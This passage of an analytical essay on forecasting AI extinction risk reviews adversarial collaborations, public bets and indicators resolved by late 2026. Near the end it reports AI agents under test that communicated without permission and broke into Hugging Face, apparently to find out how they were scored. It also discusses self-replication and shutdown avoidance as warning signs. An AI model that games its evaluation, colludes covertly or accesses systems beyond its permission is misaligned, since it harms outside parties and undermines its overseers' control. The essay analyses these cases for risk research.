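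They also disagreed about whether people would respond in time. Riley pointed to the world's record on nuclear weapons and climate change, and said regulation usually comes years after the first problems. James's forecast was low partly because safety researchers had high forecasts and were therefore working on the problem, which James called a "warning paradox".

The answers to the 2030 questions provide only indirect evidence about these arguments. For example, evaluators might find that a model can copy itself and avoid shutdown but still not know whether a much more capable successor would have any reason to kill people.

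### What each side counted as evidence

Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The skeptics thought it was the claim that humans, after surviving for hundreds of thousands of years, would die out within decades, while the concerned group thought it was the claim that humans would carry on safely alongside something much more intelligent.

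The skeptics based their view on how slowly the world usually changes. New technologies take time to spread, old ones last longer than people expect, and societies react when something goes wrong. They distrusted long theoretical arguments because each step can fail, and because many past predictions of disaster or upheaval were wrong. Blake said that "whenever theory hits reality, reality usually overwhelms theory", unless the theory has a firm basis in something like mathematics. A demonstration of dangerous behaviour would count for much more than a theoretical argument.

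The concerned group thought that ordinary historical trends were a poor guide to a new kind of intelligence. They compared it instead with the spread of humans, after which large mammals died out on most continents. They were also more willing to trust multi-step arguments when there was no direct evidence. But Wesley thought the basic case was fairly simple: people are trying to build something that could kill everyone if it wanted to, they seem to be making progress, and they don't know how to control what it would want.

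Both approaches are defensible. The skeptics knew that no past case closely matches this one and that big changes sometimes come fast, while the concerned group knew that convincing theories often turn out to be wrong. Requiring demonstrations protects against plausible but false stories, but it works badly if the first clear demonstration comes too late. Relying on theory can give an earlier warning, but it also produces many false alarms.

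A recorded call between Wesley and Blake shows how hard this was to turn into a forecasting question. Blake thought existing safeguards looked insufficient and didn't know whether people would invent better ones in time, but still forecast around one in a thousand. Wesley couldn't see how those views were consistent. The moderator suggested that Blake was allowing for a vast number of futures nobody had thought of, and Blake agreed that this might be fair. Wesley asked why humans would be fine in 99% of those futures, arguing that randomly rearranging all the atoms in the universe would hardly ever produce any humans.

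Blake's position makes sense if you expect future surprises to resemble past ones, which humanity has survived. Wesley objected that no past surprise involved anything smarter than us. It's difficult to think of an event by 2030 that would show which of them was right, and Wesley thought most of their disagreements were "not resolvable by forecasts".

Rosenberg and colleagues based these conclusions about evidence on what participants wrote and said, and on each group's greater trust in its own peers. They didn't test whether the same people reason this way about other subjects, so the difference could be specific to AI.

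### Whether better questions would have helped

The indicators may have explained so little because FRI didn't find the right ones. Some pairs had a much better crux than the median pair. Pascal, whose forecast was 9%, thought there was a 75% chance that by 2030 an AI would, without being asked, write and deploy software better at writing AI software. Ash, a skeptic whose forecast was 0.1%, gave this a 10% chance. Learning the answer should remove nearly 22% of their disagreement, mostly because Pascal would drop to 6% if it didn't happen. But nobody has found a question that removes that much disagreement for most pairs, and the best one in FRI's later *Conditional Trees* study was worth only about 6% of the maximum to the average forecaster.

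Another possibility is that 2030 is too early. The project's one later question, about explosive economic growth by 2070, offers a limited test. Learning the answer should widen the median pair's disagreement by about 5%, so an extra forty years doesn't guarantee a better crux. But participants couldn't agree whether such growth would be good news, and a question about whether people still controlled advanced AI in 2070 might have done better. Waiting also wouldn't remove the limit on how far someone who starts at 0.1% can expect to move.

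The scores may also mislead because the two sides imagined different events behind the same "yes". Alex Lawsen raised this possibility in a comment on the FRI report. Suppose two people agree that the risk would be 40% if an AI seriously resisted being shut down, and 0.1% if it only technically met the conditions for a yes. One thinks there is a 75% chance that a yes would involve serious resistance, and the other thinks there is a 2% chance. Their conditional forecasts would be about 30% and 0.9%, so they would seem to disagree about what a yes would mean, even though they would agree on the risk once they saw what had happened.

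Participants' comments on the METR question support Lawsen's point. Ash could imagine a model meeting the conditions "in an underwhelming way", and Kim's reaction would depend on whether the result was real or a model had just passed some researchers' toy test. If many participants allowed for such weak results, FRI's scores may understate how much a dramatic event would narrow the disagreement. Better wording would help but wouldn't fully solve the problem, because people's guesses about what kind of "yes" result is likely depend on how dangerous they already think AI is.

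### The same disagreement on a podcast

In *Why They Disagree* (2025), Koçak, Puranam and Truong looked for the source of the disagreement without bringing the two sides together. For the September 2026 version, they analysed what guests said about AI on the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews, from 2018 to March 2026. Two language models separately broke each guest's arguments into premises, including unstated ones, and a third checked their work and produced a final version. Each premise was classed as a definition, current fact, forecast, causal claim or value judgement.

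The models then compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and found that the conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the pairs. For each of these contradictory pairs, they looked for premises that couldn't both be true. They counted a disagreement as a "root" if it would remain after the guests settled another one.

| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share expected from how often guests used it |
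|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Current facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Value judgements | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Different definitions explain the small part of the disagreement that remains. In one pair, the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that people can manage the risks through gradual development and countermeasures, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued that permanent control of superintelligence is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. Both treated extinction as unacceptable, but they disagreed about whether AI would improve slowly enough for safety work to keep up and whether anyone could recover from a serious failure.

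Koçak and colleagues describe the main division as design versus emergence. Optimists tend to see AI as something its makers design and can therefore control, while pessimists see a process whose abilities and failures no one can fully foresee. An earlier version of *Why They Disagree* sorted premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. It also traced the dispute to causal beliefs about design and emergence, and found little disagreement over moral values.

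Koçak and colleagues cite FRI's project as independent support for their finding about values, but that support is limited because FRI mostly asked for probabilities, which are unlikely to reveal moral disagreements. The skeptics' comments are better evidence. One skeptic wrote that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity and a 25% chance were both "too damn high", so they called for the same policy response.

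In the podcast study, two doctoral students reviewed 200 extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, but they did not check how the disagreements were later sorted. The five categories also don't separate out disagreements about standards of evidence, so a guest who rejects a causal claim because it is only theoretical may be put in the same category as one who has a rival theory.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found a similar division between people who see AI as a "controllable tool" and those who see it as an "uncontrollable agent". Experts who had never heard of terms such as instrumental convergence were less worried. Some skepticism might come from not knowing the research, or worried people might read more of it. FRI's skeptics stayed skeptical even though they had read the case for concern and could explain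 instrumental convergence.

Koçak and colleagues are fairly hopeful about disagreements of this kind, because evidence can settle forecasts and researchers can test causal claims. FRI's participants had much less success when they looked for such tests.

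## 2024 to 2026: other attempts to agree on tests in advance

Other people have looked for such tests, mostly in public and under their own names. *There should be a public adversarial collaboration on AI x-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called for a leading AI safety researcher and someone who thinks the risk is small to work towards a joint view. One reader replied that the hard part would be finding a competent skeptic who cared enough to do it. The best-known attempts have mostly paired people who disagree about how fast AI will improve, though both people in a pair may be worried about where it leads.

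### FRI's conditional trees

FRI's second attempt overlapped with its first. Between May 2022 and October 2023, its staff worked on a method they called conditional trees, and McCaslin and colleagues published the results in August 2024. A conditional tree is a branching diagram of possible events in date order. Each branch has a probability, and each path ends with the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100 if events follow that path.

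FRI staff interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters one at a time, so no interviewee had to talk to an opponent. They wanted a mix of people with high and low estimates of the risk, but they found the experts through their funder and their own contacts, and 13 of the 21 put the risk above 10%. Only one put it below 1%, so FRI added the superforecasters to represent the low end.

Each interview lasted about an hour. The interviewee gave a probability of extinction and then described a path of increasingly strong warning signs at three dates. Each sign had to have at least a 10% chance of appearing, in some cases assuming the earlier ones had appeared. The interviewee then said how high the risk would be if that sign appeared. FRI first fixed the dates at 2030, 2050 and 2070, but these didn't suit people who expected very powerful AI soon, so it let later interviewees choose their own.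 It offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the most valuable questions.

FRI's staff rewrote the ideas as 75 full questions, because an idea such as "major progress in interpretability by 2030" is too vague to resolve. (Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside an AI model.) The staff looked for ways each question could resolve as yes or no for the wrong reason, and moved thresholds that made the answer too predictable.

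They then had to cut the list to 13 questions. Eight superforecasters from the 2023 project spent about a minute on each question. FRI had five colleagues who knew concerned experts well guess which questions those experts would find informative, rather than asking the experts themselves.

The stand-ins were poor at guessing how experts would score the questions. As a check, FRI had kept a question that both the superforecasters and the stand-ins had put in the bottom half, about whether AI would be buying more than $1 million of goods and services a year on its own by 2030. When real experts scored the questions, it came second among the seven that resolve by 2030. Only four experts answered it, but McCaslin and colleagues also found that the stand-ins' scores as a whole were only weakly related to the experts'. If people who work closely with a group can't predict what would change its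 mind, its opponents will probably do worse.

In the main survey, the eight superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each question, and eleven concerned experts answered three or six questions each. These are some of the average scores, as a percentage of the maximum.

| Question | Superforecasters | Concerned experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030, AI systems shut many people out of banking, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 3.55% | 1.26% |
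| By 2030, experts think extinction-level pathogens will soon be cheap and practical to make | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| By 2030, AI buys over $1 million of goods and services a year on its own | 0.02% | 0.98% |
| By 2040, machines match human intelligence (from a forecasting platform) | 0.14% | 4.19% |
| By 2050, developers shut down an expensive AI that has sought power | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| By 2070, AI spending is high, alignment looks very hard and politicians pay too little attention | 0.54% | 10.19% |
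| By 2070, no AI is both generally capable and apparently aligned | 0.37% | 14.71% |

Among the questions for 2030, both groups gave the top rank to the one about AI systems shutting people out. It would resolve yes if, for example, AI systems in some country froze the assets of at least 1% of the population for more than a year, or kept 5% of voting-age citizens from voting in a national election. But the superforecasters' score comes almost entirely from one person, for whom the question was worth about 25% of the maximum. The other seven averaged about 0.5%.

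That person gave the event a 0.5% chance and would raise their estimate of the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Multiplying 0.5% by 10% gives 0.05%, so half of this person's original estimate came from futures in which AI first did something like this. The others gave the event a much higher chance, 18% on average, but it would hardly have changed their average forecast. FRI used means here, though it had mostly used medians in the 2023 project. It argued that in a group of eight, one extreme answer may represent a real faction in a larger population, but such an answer may also be just one person's opinion.

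For the experts, the highest-scoring questions by far run until 2070, and no 2030 question scored much more than 1% of the maximum. The 2023 project's question about explosive growth by 2070 had made later dates look unpromising, at least for bringing people closer to agreement. These scores suggest that the concerned side could learn a great deal from waiting, although only five or six experts answered each 2070 question.

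The experts' highest-scoring question has the same defect as the growth question. If the world reached 2070 without an AI that was both generally capable and apparently aligned, the experts would be about 1.5 times as worried, while the superforecasters would be slightly less worried. Such a world might contain powerful AI that nobody had aligned, or no powerful AI at all, and the two groups may well have pictured different scenarios.

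FRI also compared its questions with popular ones from forecasting platforms, but it relied only on the eight skeptical superforecasters, and the experts' scores weaken the comparison. The experts scored two platform questions, and they gave one of them, about machines matching human intelligence by 2040, a higher score than any of the 2030 questions from the interviews. A safer conclusion is that the interviews produced questions on different subjects from those on the platforms. Alignment and concrete harms from AI made up 40% of the topics in FRI's set and 19% of those on the platforms, where nearly half were about how fast AI would advance.

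FRI also asked about indicators in combination, which it hadn't done in 2023. Seven of the superforecasters considered four yes-or-no questions together. Three were the ones about AI shutting people out, pathogens and power-seeking AI. The fourth was whether by 2050 AI systems would kill more than a million people without anyone intending it and the world would fail to respond effectively. Each person gave a probability for each of the sixteen possible sets of answers, and a risk of extinction for each set.

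The skeptics' average forecast was 0.94% before they knew any of the answers. It would fall to about 0.3% if all four questions resolved no, and rise to about 10% if all four resolved yes. The concerned experts started at an average of 16.8%. The skeptics would therefore still be less worried on average than the experts already were, even if AI had killed a million people and locked others out of ordinary life, extinction-level pathogens had become cheap, and an AI had sought power.

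The 0.94% is much higher than the 0.25% the superforecasters gave in July 2023. Most hadn't changed their forecasts, but by the spring of 2024 one had gone from 0.1% to 0.4% and another from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues say the changes may be due to events in between or to thinking through the scenarios.

These questions can't show whether people change their minds as planned until around 2030 at the earliest. McCaslin and colleagues put ten of them on Metaculus in August 2024 so that others could forecast them too. They admit that the method takes a lot of work, and suggest that language models could do some of it. That is more realistic now that AI forecasters, according to Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. But a conditional tree consists almost entirely of conditional forecasts, and whether AI can make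 those is the first open problem on a list Alexander drew up after talking to FRI's staff.

### Yudkowsky, Christiano and the Mathematical Olympiad

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, are both very concerned about AI. Christiano is one of the five people named in FRI's question about alignment researchers changing their minds. The two have long disagreed about the pace of AI progress. Yudkowsky expects sudden leaps that are hard to see coming, while Christiano expects steadier progress that people can extrapolate.

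In early 2022, Christiano and Yudkowsky forecast whether an AI would win gold by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which school students attempt six very difficult problems. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, gave an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky gave more than 16%.

Christiano and Yudkowsky had some trouble with the wording. Christiano first gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at any of the four contests from 2022 to 2025. But as came out in the discussion under the post, the hardest problem might happen to be a kind of inequality or equation that is difficult for people and easy for machines. Yudkowsky was forecasting a slightly different event, because he would have counted a good enough score on past problems that the AI hadn't trained on. There was no judge. One bettor on the prediction market *Will an AI get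 gold on any International Math Olympiad* promised to concede or claim victory depending on whether there was a credible public announcement that an AI built before 15 July 2025 had answered enough of that year's problems.

In July 2025, AI systems from Google and OpenAI both reached gold.

Christiano had said beforehand that Yudkowsky would get "1 bit of epistemic credit" for a gold. A bit is a factor of two, and Yudkowsky had given a gold at least 16%, twice Christiano's 8%. Someone who had thought Christiano's general picture of AI progress twice as likely to be right as Yudkowsky's should now think them equally likely. Without a gold, Christiano would have gained only about 0.13 bits, because he had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky at most 84%, a ratio of about 1.1.

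The bet yielded only one bit of evidence after more than three years, and both men had thought a gold unlikely. A reader complained at the time that the bet would have been better if Yudkowsky had picked something he thought had well over a 50% chance. Yudkowsky's forecast was closer, which is some evidence for expecting surprises but hardly shows that he could foresee this one.

Christiano also wrote down how far the result would change his forecast, which few public debaters do. He gave a gold an 8% chance and thought it might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. The averaging rule then implies that a result short of gold would have lowered it to about 23.7%. By FRI's measure, the Olympiad's value to him as a test of that question was about 0.8% of the maximum, because the large change was unlikely.

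His views have since changed by much more than that. In November 2026 he gave a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows AI down (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Patel's summary of the interview doesn't mention the Olympiad, and Christiano had said a medal would move his 2040 forecast by fifteen points, so it can't account for most of the change.

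### Marcus and Brundage's bet

Gary Marcus is a scientist and author known for his skepticism about generative AI, and Miles Brundage is a policy researcher who left OpenAI in October 2024 after six years there. On 30 December 2024, Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, announced a bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of these ten things by the end of 2027:

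- follow a new film, know when to laugh, and explain the plot and the characters' motives
- read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text
- write obituaries up to the standard of the *New York Times* without inventing anything
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without making up cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
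- write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize
- write screenplays good enough for an Oscar
- make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize
- convert mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check

They describe four of these as things an ordinary adult might do, two as expert work, and four as the limit of what the most able people can do. Going by the order of the list, the last four are the hardest, so an AI that did the other six would still need to do two of those four. They left out physical tasks, partly so that the bet wouldn't depend on advances in hardware.

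If AI succeeds, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it doesn't, Brundage will give $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. At those odds, Brundage should want the bet only if he thinks the chance of success is above 91%. Marcus could accept it at almost any lower probability. He later added a note asking readers not to infer his beliefs from the odds. In January 2025, the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning.

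A panel that both men accept will judge the tasks, with broad discretion and as many months as it needs. AI can be credited with a task even if nobody has built a system for it, as long as the judges think someone could have done so at modest cost, for example with $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. This rule prevents Marcus from winning only because a task, such as writing screenplays, wasn't profitable enough for anyone to attempt, but the judges may have to predict how a system that was never built would have performed. No ruling is due until after the end of 2027.

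Marcus and Brundage have already had to clarify two of the tasks. They added the newspaper's standard for the obituaries. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the proofs, he and Ernest Davis, who had first proposed that task, worked out an easier version. The AI now has to convert every one of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, and the papers may rely only on results already in computer-checked libraries or reachable with a limited amount of further reading. The published terms still listed that limit as "TBA". Nobody has clarified what makes a book worthy of a Pulitzer.

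Marcus and Brundage agree that success at eight tasks would be strong evidence that AI had become general. Neither gave a probability that the result would change, and the bet isn't about catastrophe. Marcus worries about rapid progress if work on aligning AI with human values doesn't keep up, and Brundage thinks there should be "brakes". A win for Brundage might make both of them more worried, but it might not change the views of FRI's skeptics. The median skeptic had expected to learn nothing about the risk from a question almost the same as Marcus's coding task.

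### AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

Two of the most widely read forecasts of 2025 appeared in the same month. In *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others described AI automating AI research and becoming superintelligent within a few years. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI would change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did.

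That July, Larsen, Kapoor and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini attended a workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where participants spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near term and were all surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted a statement of what the two camps agreed on, and they published it that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). It lists eleven points of agreement, about half of them forecasts and half policies.

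They agreed that by 2027 or 2028 AI might outscore human experts on every capability test that the leading companies were then reporting, and that at the end of 2029 it might still fail at something as simple as booking a flight to Paris. They thought "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can do, but faster and more cheaply, would probably not arrive before 2029. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, agreed with this last point "only barely". Their median dates were 2030, 2033 and 2035 respectively.

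This much agreement made it harder to find a test, because the two camps predicted much the same results for the next few years but disagreed about what those results would mean. Kapoor and Narayanan think AI can beat experts on a test of software engineering and still be unable to replace software engineers. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen accept that there is a gap between doing well on tests and doing the job, but they think it is smaller. They treat some tests of AI research skills as important evidence of how close AI research is to being automated.

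The two camps agree that if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, Kapoor and Narayanan's view will have failed or stopped being useful. This resembles the case of Alice and Bob and the growth question, but strong AGI is so close to the thing in dispute that it gives little warning. Kapoor and Narayanan name one possible earlier sign in a footnote. They say they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, with each generation of AI building a better one, but they don't say how much more likely or what would count as achieving it.

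Earlier exchanges between the two camps help explain why they found so few near-term tests. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the *AI 2027* side at AI Futures Project, argued against six claims in *AI as Normal Technology*. Several of those claims are about a later stage, including that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists and that people can control it safely without solving alignment. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from Kapoor and Narayanan's side, has sections on why it is hard to find a middle ground and how hard it is to understand one worldview when you are committed to another.

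A reader of the joint statement asked what specific evidence over the next two or three years would most change each side's mind. Kapoor and colleagues didn't name any, but said that metrics for telling the two futures apart in advance would be an important contribution and that they were working on some together.

The two camps agreed on much more about policy, where they didn't need to agree on a test. Both think people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that AI shouldn't have autonomous control of nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions. They want independent audits and stronger protection for whistleblowers. They also agree that very rapid progress inside a company would be dangerous if it happened in secret, so governments should watch for it.

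### Erdil and Kokotajlo in November 2026

A year after the joint statement, Kokotajlo expected things to happen much sooner. He thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027, and he expected superintelligence that year too. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel brought him together with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind whose median date for full automation is 2040.

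Patel had planned a debate, but Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed about more than he expected. They mainly disagreed about whether an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, which Erdil put at around 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. On FRI's scale, 20% against 50% is a disagreement of about 0.18, compared with 0.49 for Blake and Yael, the typical pair from the 2023 project. Patel reports that neither thought the difference was huge, and that both thought civilisation needed a plan either way.

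Erdil traced the disagreement to the "software-only singularity". This is the idea that even with roughly fixed amounts of computing power and real-world data, better AI systems could find more efficient ways to use them, which would produce better systems again. The loop might run long enough to fit ten years of progress into six months. Erdil didn't think the evidence was strong enough to give this much more than a 10 to 20% chance over the next three years. Kokotajlo thought that once AI had fully automated AI research, progress would more likely than not accelerate a lot, and that weaknesses such as needing huge amounts of data would then disappear fairly quickly.

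This disagreement is more specific than those in the joint statement, and it suggests a two-stage test. The first stage is whether AI fully automates AI research, and the second is whether progress then speeds up dramatically with about the same computing power. Full automation alone wouldn't refute Erdil, since he mainly doubts the speedup.

They also disagreed about how well AI systems would treat people if the systems far outnumbered and outthought them, and about how relevant it is that today's systems mostly seem nice. This would be difficult to test in advance, because another year of friendly behaviour would reassure only someone who already thinks weaker systems are a good guide to how stronger ones will behave.

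The conversation ended with predictions for 2027. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, the online games shop, and that can control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. The first is close to one of Marcus's ten tasks, so even Erdil, who puts full automation at 2040, expects Brundage to be at least partly right by the deadline. Patel's summary includes no odds or judge for these predictions, and nothing about how much either man would change his mind if he were wrong. If 2027 ends without superintelligence, Kokotajlo's main prediction will have been wrong, but he had already allowed that AI research might not be automated until 2028 or 2029.

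## Which of the 2023 indicators had come true by December 2026

Participants in FRI's project made their forecasts in April and May 2023, and at least one of their questions already has an answer. AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous math problems. The median concerned participant had given this kind of success a 10% chance by 2030, and the median skeptic had given it 20%.

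The table gives my reading of where the main questions stood in early December 2026, not rulings by FRI or any of the panels it planned to use. "Open" means that I know of no event that clearly meets the conditions and that the deadline hasn't passed.

| By 2030 | Concerned median | Skeptic median | Status | Who would rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved Hilbert problem or a Millennium Prize problem | 10% | 20% | Met | Open Philanthropy researchers |
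| AI reliably writes bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines | 65% | 70% | Close, possibly met | FRI uses Metaculus's conditions |
| AI forecasts better than ten superforecasters | 33% | 19% | Roughly level, but the test is in 2030 | Nobody named; accuracy scores decide |
| Developers try to shut down a power-seeking AI | 30% | 5% | Arguable | Nobody named |
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can replicate, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | Open | The evaluators, or experts if they disagree |
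| AI causes over 10,000 deaths or over $10 billion of damage within three days | 17% | 3% | Open | Nobody named |
| Two AI disasters of increasing size | 5% | 0.25% | Open | Open Philanthropy researchers |
| The US requires testing of AI before deployment | 80% | 10% | Open | Nobody named |
| Four of Muehlhauser's 12 policies are being implemented | 65% | 15% | Open | Nobody named |
| The US government has formally implemented five of them | 36% | 50% | Open | Forecasters recommended equally by both camps, if unclear |
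| Corporate AI investment falls to a quarter of its 2021 level | 12% | 5% | Open, and far from a yes | A published dataset |

### The mathematics question

The answer to FRI's mathematics question is yes if an AI system is responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, any unsolved problem on David Hilbert's 1900 list, or any unsolved Millennium Prize problem, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Rosenberg and colleagues define "responsible" quite broadly, since people can write the prompts as long as the panel agrees that prompting the AI is how they found the key pieces of the solution.

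On my reading, that had happened by 8 September 2026. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents an AI-generated proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can develop a singularity in finite time, meaning that a smooth flow can break down. Mathematicians had been trying to settle this question for about 90 years. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), 10,000 autonomous agents found the proof under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians, using a model that wasn't publicly available. The proof also passed a check in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step of an argument.

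The Clay Mathematics Institute states the Navier-Stokes problem in four versions, and OpenAI's system proved the two that amount to a disproof, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). A week before the announcement, OpenAI had set the model to work on all six unsolved Millennium problems. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher.

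Credit is disputed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had spent nearly a year on closely related problems. Buckmaster said OpenAI started only after it heard about their work. The pair had used OpenAI's coding assistant, and he asked whether the new model had trained on their sessions. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before the pair released it, but that it couldn't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models.

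The panel might have to consider this if it suspected that the key pieces came from Buckmaster and Alpöge. But those two had been using AI systems too, so the answer might still be yes.

The dispute stopped mattering for FRI's question on 20 November, when Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, amounts to a tight limit on how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. It qualifies both as a Millennium problem and as part of Hilbert's eighth problem. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) quotes Alpöge's written statement that he discovered the proof "working with Claude", Anthropic's AI model.

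Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean code, without an ordinary paper. Checking the code took about a day. That evening, Sutherland (2026) reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that two independently written checkers accepted the full proof.

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A computer can confirm a proof of the wrong statement, so they also checked that Alpöge's theorem was exactly the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics that experts had already vetted. Two of the checkers they used come with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof.

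The panel would therefore only have to decide who found the key pieces. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) summarises Alpöge's account. He says he steered the work, starting in an easier setting and then moving to one where he could try to combine two ideas. Late in the argument, Claude made a suggestion that he considers crucial. A strict panel could say that a person supplied some of the key pieces. That would be much harder to say of the Navier–Stokes proof, so I date the yes from that proof in September, ten weeks before the Riemann result.

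### What the answer was worth in 2023

The mathematics question did very badly on FRI's measures. The median skeptic expected to learn nothing about the risk of catastrophe from the answer. For the median concerned participant it was worth 0.29% of the maximum, and success would have been mildly good news. The concerned group's median forecast of catastrophe was 20% if AI solved such a problem and 23.75% if it didn't. (Both are below the group's starting median of 25%, because the figures can come from different people.)

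Participants spent at most ten minutes on this question, and FRI didn't collect detailed reasons. Some in the concerned group may have hoped that an AI able to find proofs would also help with alignment, which is partly a mathematical problem. Going by the 2023 answers, the events of autumn 2026 should have left the skeptics' views unchanged and moved the concerned group's views slightly closer to them.

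Yudkowsky, by contrast, called the Riemann hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" in a post that Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. He argued that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including making better AI. He also said that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign more often than any other single challenge.

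FRI's concerned participants hadn't treated it as one, though they were forecasting something broader. The answer to their question would be yes if a machine solved any problem on the list, even the one easiest for it, and in September an attempt on six problems solved one. Yudkowsky made a similar distinction. He thought you could still reasonably ask after the earlier results whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to suit it, but not after this one. A question about the Riemann hypothesis alone might have produced more alarming conditional forecasts in 2023. Forecasters would probably also have given it a lower probability, since according to Yudkowsky they still expected a proof around 2035 a week before Alpöge announced his.

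The skeptics forecast this better, but only by a factor of two, and both groups thought a yes was unlikely. Like Christiano and Yudkowsky's bet on the Mathematical Olympiad, this is one bit of evidence about who forecasts AI progress better. It is weaker evidence about who is right about extinction, because neither group had thought the two were closely connected.

### Code and forecasting

The Riemann proof is also relevant to the question about bug-free code, for which FRI's threshold was 10,000 lines. The proof has 17 million lines. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, writes that this is probably more than all the Lean code people have ever written.

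But Lean code is a special case. An ordinary program can compile and still do the wrong thing, such as charging a customer twice. A Lean proof that passes the checks and proves the right statement has no bugs that matter. The AI can also run the checker as it works and try again whenever a step fails. Most software has no such checker, and people find many of its faults only after they start using it.

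FRI's question also includes the word "reliably". One enormous success shows that an AI can write a lot of correct code, but not how often it would succeed if asked for a hundred different programs. I think the question's condition is close to being met and may already have been. Marcus and Brundage included almost the same task in their bet, so their panel may have to decide what counts as bug-free soon after the end of 2027, two years before FRI's deadline.

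AI systems have caught up with very good human forecasters. In Metaculus's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August 2026. The humans finished ahead by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small that spring but had been 20 points a year earlier.

The Metaculus result doesn't satisfy FRI's question, which requires a single AI system to be more accurate than the median forecast of ten superforecasters, so a tie isn't enough. Metaculus combined ten bots and compared them with professionals who needn't be superforecasters.

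The choice of questions also matters. FRI planned a standard set of 100. Half would have a long run of past data, such as the price of oil or the number of flu cases in the US. The other half would not; FRI's example was a close mayoral election in a small town in New York. An AI that can read every published data series might do very well on the first half and have little advantage on the second.

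The contest is also set for 2030, so no result from 2026 can settle it. But a 20-point gap closed within a year, which suggests that both medians, 33% and 19%, were too low. The concerned group's median was closer to what now looks likely.

### The Hugging Face break-in and the METR question

The METR question, the strongest convergent crux in the project, is harder to assess. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. METR investigated and reported its findings that August. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them had been communicating without permission, and about 700 of those joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how OpenAI was scoring the test.

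Of the three abilities in the question, the break-in comes closest to showing that the agents could acquire resources. They got into systems they hadn't been given access to, though FRI means resources that a model could use to run and replicate. The break-in doesn't show that the agents could plan how to copy themselves, because attacking another company's computers is different from copying themselves onto them. It is also little evidence of whether they could resist shutdown, which would mean continuing to run while people tried to switch them off.

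The break-in meets FRI's condition about realism, since it happened to a real company. But someone still has to draw the general conclusion about all three abilities, and an investigation of one incident doesn't do that.

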